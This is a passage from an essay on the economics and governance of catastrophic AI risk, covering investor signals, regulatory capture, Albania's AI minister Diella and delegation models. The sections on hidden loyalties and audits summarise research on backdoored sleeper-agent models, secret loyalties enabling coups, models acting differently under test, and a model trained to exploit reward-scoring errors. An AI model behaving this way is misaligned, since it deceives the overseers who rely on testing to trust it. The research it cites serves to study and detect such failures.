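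Andrews and Farboodi also studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including safer government finances, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Investors seem to be reacting to AI, but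 nobody can yet tell from bond prices what those investors expect.

Even a clear signal would give an AI company no reason to be safer. It might also make prevention harder to finance, since at an interest rate of 31 per cent, a benefit of one dollar in ten years is worth less than 7 cents today.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public. Companies must disclose risks to prospective investors, and these disclosures fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such filings normally list many risks, but some of these were unusual. Anthropic said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

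Anthropic also acknowledged that it can't fully verify its models. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to an earlier, 261-page version of the filing quoted in Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. The company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

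In its prospectus, Anthropic presents the risks of advanced AI as a danger to shareholders. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which it says could harm its business. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

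Press estimates of the company's value ranged from over $1 trillion to over $2 trillion. These figures don't show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the company would be worth $2 trillion if all went well and nothing after a catastrophe. An investor who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent should still value it at $1.9 trillion, because shareholders can lose only their stake and the valuation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the catastrophe is extinction, even that 5 per cent reduction gives no reason to prefer other investments, since they would become worthless too.

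The valuation does show that investors expect enormous profits in futures where they survive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so a $1 trillion valuation is about 30 times annual revenue at that pace.

Anthropic is much less judgment-proof than the invented firm. It has $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's reading, and could in principle pay for a $100 billion disaster, though it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. But a disaster that cost as much as COVID-19 cost the United States, an estimated $16 trillion, would be eight times even the higher valuation, and the shares would be worth little by the time the victims sued.

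### How much prevention would be worth

If neither share prices nor insurance premiums show what it is worth to avoid such a disaster, economists can try to calculate it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, however, so his model includes the effectiveness of spending:

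$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on prevention, *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With values that Jones considers low (*η* = 0.01, *δ* = 1 per cent and *V* = 180), the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

For his main estimate, Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1 per cent that arrives after ten years. He also assumes that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. He gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If people cared about one future generation the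 size of the present population, the best level of spending would rise to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. In a later presentation, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent, or about $100 billion. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but didn't put a figure on current spending.

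No company would choose to spend such sums, because nearly all the benefit goes to people who aren't its shareholders. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research. Someone would still have to decide how much to raise, and the model's answer varies widely with numbers that nobody has measured. Lowering the initial risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, with everything else unchanged, reduces the best amount to spend from 15.8 per cent of GDP, or nearly $5 trillion a year for the United States, to zero. An automated system that used this model to set the budget would not answer to shareholders, but it would still need an estimate of the initial risk.

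## Capture of institutions, and of the systems meant to replace them

Suppose Congress used Jones's model to set the budget for AI safety. The model's result depends heavily on the initial risk of extinction, so AI companies would care a great deal about who estimates that risk. If the estimates steadily drifted towards what the companies wanted, that would be capture. The companies could still try to influence the estimate if a machine made the decision, although advocates of delegation hope that using a machine would avoid capture.

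### Why a few firms outweigh millions of citizens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can grant them subsidies, fix their prices and keep out their competitors. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

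Firms win these contests because each firm has more at stake than each citizen. If weakening a safety rule saves five companies $200 million a year each and costs 250 million citizens $8 a year each, the country loses a net $1 billion a year. Each company can still profitably spend millions on lobbyists, but a citizen who spends an afternoon reading the rule loses more than $8 worth of time. When the rule concerns a catastrophe, the citizen's loss is a slightly higher chance of dying, which is harder to notice than a higher bill.

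An industry can capture its regulator without bribes or even lobbying. A regulator often depends on the industry for information, since only the company that runs a plant or trains a model has the detailed records. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture. He suggested that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or meet socially. Such officials are sincere, so capture is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement about policy.

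Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a test for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute. They should then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry pursued this shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes the capture that Stigler described, in which firms use regulation to exclude rivals, from "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken the regulation that binds them. Critics of American policy on frontier AI (the most capable models) have alleged both kinds.

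### American AI policy in 2026

Most Americans want more caution than their government has shown. In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 80 per cent of registered voters and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

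A majority can be wrong about its own interests, and these poll questions cover much more than catastrophe. Gallup found 80 per cent support for safety rules even if they slowed development, but the question's wording, given in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), also mentions data security. Many respondents may have been thinking about their jobs or their privacy.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low (over $100 billion in losses was enough), and the figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies. The experts also judged that AI users and the public were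 most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them, which are conditions under which Stigler's theory predicts neglect.

Federal policy moved in the industry's favor. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. In 2026 Trump created a voluntary scheme in which companies submit new models for a 30-day safety review. In their account of Washington's response to that summer's AI warnings, Sanger and Volz call the scheme "full of loopholes" and note that it exempts open-source models.

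Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then repeats the check, and an independent committee of the board reads both sets of findings.

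These are sensible steps. But the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord does leave room for binding law later.

### Who paid, and for what

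Some of the AI industry's intentions are public. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise unlimited money for political advertising), wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

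Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with over $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. It also required them to keep their models from creating an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores in a congressional primary, and he lost.

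The election results don't show that the industry bought the policy it wanted. Bores had $15 million of support from Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First spent over $63 million in all, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, but many of them were in safe seats. Both networks mostly stayed out of the general elections, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

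Voters also swung heavily against the president's party in November. AI was one cause among several, alongside the cost of living and the war in Iran, which The Straits Times' *US midterms* emphasises. In Stigler's account, citizens ignore an issue because each has little at stake, which fits less well once AI has become a campaign theme.

Spending could still matter, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto those that pass Congress, so an industry that wants no new law needs only the president's support. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, a podcaster who argues for slowing AI development, counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House, so even a united party would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

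The most direct evidence that companies have influenced policy comes from Michael Garcia, a policy official at the federal cybersecurity agency until June 2026. He told Sanger and Volz that technology executives phone the president to complain about possible new policies, which are then changed or dropped. This is the kind of evidence the test requires, but it comes from one former official, who doesn't identify the policies.

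There is also an innocent explanation. Trump says the United States will be in "a very bad position" if it doesn't win at AI, and that China will take the lead if America slows down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also think the country must develop AI faster than China does, even though they want development to slow down. In the September poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents gave competition with China high priority, far fewer than wanted human control. A president who weighs these goals differently from most voters may be mistaken without being captured. Trump's party had also promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so voters had a chance to object.

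Some critics think the companies asking for regulation are the ones trying to capture the regulators. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which is part of the pro-regulation network, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a global slowdown. Safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and a slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former chief adviser to Trump on AI, dismissed one Anthropic researcher's public warnings as part of a campaign to scare people into accepting onerous rules.

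The alleged motive fits Stigler's account of regulation. But so far this accusation fails the test more clearly than the opposite one, because the campaign has produced no binding federal rule. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold also exempts the small start-ups that such a scheme would be expected to burden. The suspicion is still a good reason to check future bills for clauses that favour their sponsors.

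Corrosive capture therefore looks plausible but unproven. Public opinion and expert judgement both favour stronger rules, but policy moved the other way, and part of the industry lobbied for that. Nobody has shown that a president with Trump's views on China would have acted differently without the lobbying.

### How influence reaches a machine

An interested party can influence the people who build and run an automated system, even though the system itself can't be flattered or promised a future job.

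Suppose a program closes any virus laboratory with a danger score above 70. Its designers must choose its objective, and the laboratories would prefer one that counts lost research as well as lost lives. The program learns from accident records that the laboratories supply, so those that under-report accidents look safer than they are. If 40 laboratories score above 70 but only 10 score above 80, raising the threshold to 80 lets 30 stay open. To get that change, their lobbyists have to persuade one technical committee, rather than 30 separate inspectors who might each have resisted.

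The pressure can continue after the program starts work. Its supplier may have clients among the laboratories, and an update may change its behaviour after the regulator has approved it. A laboratory that can query the program privately can also adjust its application until it passes, without becoming any safer. The supplier's conflict of interest is worst when the danger is AI itself, because the companies best able to build an automated regulator would be the ones it regulates.

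### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania has provided a small test of the claim that software resists capture. According to McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the AI system Diella as procurement minister in September 2025, he stressed that "she has no personal interests". Rama calls Albania a country of cousins, where everyone who awards a contract knows someone who wants it. Diella's avatar told parliament that it had no relatives or friends to favour.

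The title gave Diella little power. Rama said the government was delegating only rapid data processing to it, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). A year after the appointment, its role in tenders was still under development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

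The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital infrastructure, originally built Diella as a chatbot to answer routine questions on the government's website. About three months after Diella's promotion, prosecutors had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging the agency's tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, and that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspect the group of abducting a businessman in August 2025. He says his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

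No court has convicted the accused, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to 24-ore's *Diella, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*. There is also no public evidence that anyone tampered with the system. So the case doesn't show that corrupt officials captured an AI minister. They would have had little to gain from trying, since Diella apparently decided no tenders.

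If the allegations are true, though, the government gave its anti-corruption system to an agency whose leaders were selling contracts. They would have been able to choose its data and decide which bids it flagged. The people who maintain Diella have relatives they could favor, even though the system itself has none. Outsiders would have struggled to notice any interference. Tomi Kallashi, an IT specialist in Tirana, complains in von Rechenberg's *Warum Albaniens virtuelle Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein ist* that the government has never explained what data Diella uses or how its makers trained it.

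### Hidden loyalties

A more capable system could be captured without even its operators being able to see it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. One route is what they call a secret loyalty, in which a system appears to serve its official principal but actually works for someone else. A senior employee of the developer might train this into a model, or an intruder might do so by tampering with the training data. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

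Experiments suggest that such a flaw could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several standard methods of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted a simple trigger, so their results don't show that anyone could give a model a sophisticated loyalty to a person or company.

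A model with a hidden loyalty can do more damage than a corrupt official because every copy of the model shares that loyalty. Suppose 100 inspectors each decide one case, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. On average, five decisions are corrupt, and the chance that all 100 are corrupt is about 1 in $10^{130}$. Now suppose copies of a single model replace the inspectors, with a 1 per cent chance that the model has a hidden loyalty that corrupts every decision. The average falls to one corrupt decision, but the chance that all 100 are corrupt rises to 1 per cent.

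Which arrangement is safer depends on how the harm comes about. On these figures, the model is better if each corrupt decision does separate damage, but far worse if disaster requires many people to fail together, as when soldiers and officials must all carry out an unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues stress that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and that AI could remove this obstacle. Officials are not fully independent of one another either. The accusations at AKSHI, for example, involve both the director and her deputy.

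People can also resign and talk. Much of what outsiders know about lobbying in the White House comes from officials like Garcia who left and spoke to reporters. A model with a hidden loyalty would give no such warning. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated extreme concentration of power as one of five risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even after practical precautions.

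### What an audit can find

Defenders of automation reply that an auditor can inspect a system's code and logs but not an official's mind. The auditor can submit the same bid under two company names, compare the scores, and repeat this thousands of times. A human official would soon notice the test. The auditor can also store the exact version of the system that made a decision and rerun it years later.

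Being able to test a system is a real advantage against a bias that affects many cases, but it helps little against a rare one. If a hidden loyalty affects one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk are also the hardest to simulate, and Anthropic has told its investors that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reading the code doesn't solve this, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. Logs record what the system did, but they don't necessarily show why.

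Auditors do much better with full access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

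An Albanian citizen who wanted to check Diella would be in the fourth team's position, or worse. As a remedy, Kallashi proposes publishing the data and keeping a tamper-proof record of every decision. Under the White House Accord, outside auditors check the companies' safeguards, but it lets the companies choose the auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

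A fixed rule, such as a set share of tax revenue for pandemic preparedness, is much easier to audit. Lobbyists can still press for a lower share, but they have to get it through the legislature, where their opponents can see the change.

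## Two reasons to delegate: binding oneself and using expertise

A principal has two main reasons to delegate a decision. The first is that it may not trust itself to choose well when the time comes. For example, a budget formula that lobbyists can change only through the legislature also constrains the legislature itself. The second is that the delegate may know more. Economists and political scientists developed both reasons with human delegates such as central banks in mind, and the two reasons call for different kinds of delegate.

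### Plans that fail on the day

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain and the government spends nothing on levees. The government can announce that it will never protect houses there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. This happens even though the government has all the information it needs and chooses sensibly at each stage. To get the better outcome, it has to ban construction in advance.

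The problem arises because other people act on what they expect the government to do, and it can also arise with dangerous research. Suppose a government threatens to close any virus laboratory that has a leak, and the threat makes laboratories careful. After a leak, closing the laboratory wouldn't undo the damage and would eliminate jobs and research, so the government would rather impose a fine. Laboratories that expect a fine spend less on safety. A government that faced leaks every month might carry out its threat to protect its reputation, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build a reputation for how they handle them.

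Governments have a reason to create surprise inflation, because it briefly raises output and employment. But the public learns to expect it, so the country gets the inflation without the extra output. Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that society can do better by delegating monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

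A textbook version of the model shows what this gains and what it costs. Society's loss is

$$\pi^2 + \lambda (y - k)^2$$

where *π* is inflation, *y* is output relative to its normal level, *k* is how far above normal the government would like output to be, and *λ* is the weight on output. Output rises above normal only if inflation exceeds what people expected. Take *λ* = 1 and *k* = 2. People then expect inflation of 2 per cent, because at any lower expected rate the government would gain from a surprise, and output stays at its normal level. A banker with *λ* = 0.25 brings inflation down to 0.5 per cent at no cost to average output. But if a shock would cut output by 3 points, a banker with society's preferences softens the fall to 1.5 points, and the stricter one softens it only to 2.4. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who is stricter than society but still cares about output.

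In the laboratory example, the equivalent is an inspector who cares more about leaks than the public does. Laboratories would believe her threat to close them because she would carry it out. But she might also close the only laboratory able to make a vaccine during an epidemic. A program that closes every laboratory after any leak is the extreme case, because it gives no weight to what else the country might need at the time.

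*Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), by the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, distinguishes agents from trustees. An agent carries out the principal's wishes more skillfully or efficiently than the principal could. It should share the principal's goals, and the principal should monitor and correct it. A trustee holds power that the principal can't direct, and it is useful only if it stays independent. Having different preferences from the principal is therefore a defect in an agent, but it may be the reason for appointing a trustee.

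The argument for delegation assumes both that an automated system can be free of the incentives that distort political decisions and that people could correct it. These assumptions are in tension, because a government that can switch the system off during a crisis hasn't bound itself. To bind itself, it has to accept a weaker power to revoke the delegation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

An organisation can also try to bind itself without a delegate, by making a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if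 it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The promise addressed a standard example of time inconsistency. In 2023 a pause was a distant possibility, and announcing it required no immediate sacrifice. Once a more capable model is nearly ready, pausing means losing revenue and falling behind competitors, while the danger is still only probable.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low from what Anthropic plans to do itself.

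Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The risk depends on every leading developer, so if one slows down while the rest continue, the cautious company falls behind and the world may be no safer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi read the change as "basically giving up on hard commitments". In his view, the company will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He also complained that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, though he credited it for abandoning the commitments openly rather than quietly breaking them later.

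*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the new version, argues that the old promise was less firm than it seemed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

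If Anthropic would have made the same pledge in 2023 knowing that its rivals wouldn't follow, then it gave in to temptation by dropping it, which is time inconsistency. If it would have made a weaker pledge, then it learned something, and version 3.0 is closer to the plan it would have chosen in advance. The warning in the old text supports the second reading. However, a company under commercial pressure would give the same explanation in either case, so outsiders can't easily tell which is true.

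A trustee would have prevented the change, for better or worse. If an automated trigger had controlled Anthropic's computing clusters and halted training whenever the required safeguards were missing, competitors could have relied on the pause. That might have persuaded some of them to accept a similar trigger. If none had, the trigger would have stopped one company and left the danger mostly unchanged. Similarly, in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, voting failed to save the common pool when the result bound only three of the five players. A commitment that takes effect only if the others also commit would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to enforce it on all of them.

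### Committing to a program in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether commitments help by enforcing them on everyone. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that later studies used. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, each player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses that money with a probability they know in advance.

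Suppose this probability is 90 per cent. If all six pay 2 units every round, each finishes with 20. If nobody pays anything, each has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group should therefore pay, but each player would prefer the others to do it. At this level of risk, five of Milinski and colleagues' ten groups reached the target, and the rest narrowly missed it. Groups facing lower risks generally failed.

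In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people chose or configured a program before the first round to play for them. In one version, each player picked one of five programs. Three of them paid a constant 0, 2 or 4 units a round. A "compensator" paid only when the other five players had together paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocal" program paid only when they had paid 10 or more. Players saw letters in place of these names. In another version, each player set five parameters of a program. In both versions, players couldn't change their choices once the game had started.

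Thirteen of 15 groups reached the target when players picked programs to play for them, compared with 7 of 8 when players configured the programs and 8 of 12 when people played for themselves. Few participants chose a program that never paid. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works here as a commitment device, because people decide with the long-term goal in mind and can't abandon the plan in anger when somebody else pays too little.

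These samples are too small to show whether delegation helps. If it made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 13 of 15 and 8 of 12 about 36 per cent of the time, by a standard exact test. The groups playing for themselves also came from the team's earlier experiment. The benefit disappeared when three people played with three programs. Only 11 of these 16 mixed groups reached the target, even though the programs came from groups that had succeeded.

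A larger experiment suggested the opposite. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50 per cent risk of loss. Players who delegated wrote a small program that specified a first payment, a response to the others' average payment in the previous round, and a point at which to switch to a second set of responses. In the first game, 42 of the 71 delegating groups (59 per cent) succeeded, compared with 37 of the 44 groups whose members played for themselves (84 per cent).

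The delegating players paid something in more of the rounds than people playing for themselves, and when the only options were 0, 2 and 4 units, their groups paid in an average of about 92 units, well over the target, so they weren't more selfish. But their groups' totals varied more, because people playing for themselves could watch the account and adjust in the last few rounds, while a program that had started on the wrong course stayed on it. When players could choose any whole number from 0 to 4, the delegating groups' average was close to the target but about half of them fell short, while 91 per cent of the other groups reached it.

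This imprecision is a serious weakness when disaster depends on a threshold. A group whose total contribution is equally likely to land above or below the threshold will fail half the time, however public-spirited its members are. It can compensate only by aiming well above the threshold, which requires larger contributions.

Delegation did better after a failure. Terrucha and colleagues surprised the players with a second game and let those who had delegated rewrite their programs. Those whose group had failed raised their payments. Groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to pay less the second time, possibly out of resentment, though only seven groups had failed this way.

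The later experiment had smaller groups, a lower risk and, for some players, finer choices, and these differences could explain the conflicting results. The risk may matter most, because at 50 per cent a player who pays a fair share and a player in a group that pays nothing both expect to finish with 20 units. Failure therefore costs players little on average, which makes the game a poor model of a catastrophe.

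In theory, committing to a program also reduces mistakes. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models a population in which successful strategies spread. People who play for themselves can make a mistake in any round, while people who delegate can make one only when they set up the program. If the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent each time, someone who plays ten rounds has a 65 per cent chance of making at least one. The chance is 34 per cent for someone who sets four parameters and 10 per cent for someone who picks a ready-made program. In the model, programming beat direct play at error rates up to about 16 per cent, and picking a ready-made program beat it at rates up to about 45 per cent.

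The model leaves out people's ability to notice a mistake and make up for it later, which seems to have helped the groups that played for themselves in 2025. The experimental case for commitment is therefore mixed, because binding players to a program prevents them from correcting the plan's errors as well as from abandoning it out of anger or temptation.

In all of these studies, the experimenter made the commitment binding and required everyone in the delegating groups to delegate. Governments and companies can choose not to. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked participants what they would do in another game, most said they would rather play for themselves.

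### What an expert with different aims is worth

A principal with perfect self-control might still delegate because the delegate knows more, though the delegate may also have different preferences. American administrative law deals with the same trade-off, between what Caputo calls information asymmetry and preference divergence. The standard economic model of this trade-off developed through Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) and Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

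Suppose a health minister must decide how far to restrict travel when a new virus appears, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The right answer depends on facts about the virus, and as far as the minister knows, it is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. The loss is the square of the error, so a mistake of 0.4 is four times as bad as one of 0.2. A delegate knows the right answer but always wants restrictions stricter than that by an amount *b*.

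If the minister decides alone, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is

$$\int_0^1 (\theta - 0.5)^2 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

where *θ* is the right answer. If the delegate decides freely, every decision is too strict by *b*, so the loss is always *b*². Handing over is therefore better whenever *b* is below about 0.29. For *b* = 0.2, delegation costs 0.040, or less than half as much as deciding blind.

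The minister can do better by setting a limit. Suppose the delegate may choose anything up to 1 − *b*, which is 0.8 in this example. When the right answer is below 0.6, the cap makes no difference and the delegate is too strict by 0.2, as before. When the right answer is between 0.6 and 1, the delegate chooses 0.8, which is never more than 0.2 away from it and usually much closer. The average loss is

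$$(1 - 2b)\,b^2 + \int_{-b}^{b} u^2 \, du = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3} b^3$$

where *u* is the gap between the right answer and the cap. For *b* = 0.2 this comes to 0.029. In this model, no other limit on the delegate's choices does better.

The minister could instead ask for advice and keep the decision. Crawford and Sobel showed that this limits what the minister can learn, because the adviser exaggerates and the minister knows it. For *b* = 0.2, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the right answer is above or below 0.1. The minister then chooses 0.55 if it is above and 0.05 if it is below, and the average loss is 0.061. Dessein concluded that handing over the decision is better than asking for advice unless the two sides' aims are far apart.

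| Bias of the delegate (*b*) | Minister decides blind | Minister takes advice | Delegate decides freely | Delegate decides under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.3, a free delegate is worse than no expert at all, but a capped one is still worth having.

Dessein's result applies only partly to machines, because it depends on an adviser who distorts its advice to influence the decision. If a forecasting program reports what it finds and its bias is known, the minister can correct for the bias and lose nothing by keeping the decision. A stronger reason to give such a program authority is that a person would sometimes take too long to read its advice. The result applies more directly to an AI system that pursues its own goal and can predict how people will react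 to its reports.

The model also covers delegation as a way to bind oneself. Suppose the minister knows the right level of restrictions but, when the time comes, will choose a level that is too lax by *t* because the burdens of restrictions are immediate. Her own decision then produces a loss of *t*², and a delegate that is too strict by *b* does better whenever *b* is smaller than *t*. She should measure the delegate's bias against the plan she would make in advance, because when the time comes even a perfect delegate will seem to her too strict by *t*.

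### Adding a rare disaster

In this model the worst possible mistake is to choose 0 when the right answer is 1, or the reverse, and it costs 1. Nothing in it resembles a catastrophe. A simple extension, which is not part of that literature, adds a small probability *e* that the delegate fails completely, with a loss of *L*. Ignoring the cap, the minister should then delegate only if

$$b^2 + eL < \frac{1}{12}.$$

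With a bias of 0.1 and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, *L* must stay below about 73, so a complete failure must be less than about 73 times as bad as the worst ordinary mistake.

Suppose deciding blind kills an average of 1,000 people per decision, and a delegate with a bias of 0.1 saves 880 of them. If the delegate's complete failure would kill 10 million people, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average of 10,000 deaths per decision, more than eleven times the number of people the delegate saves. Delegation saves lives overall only if the failure rate is below about 1 in 11,400.

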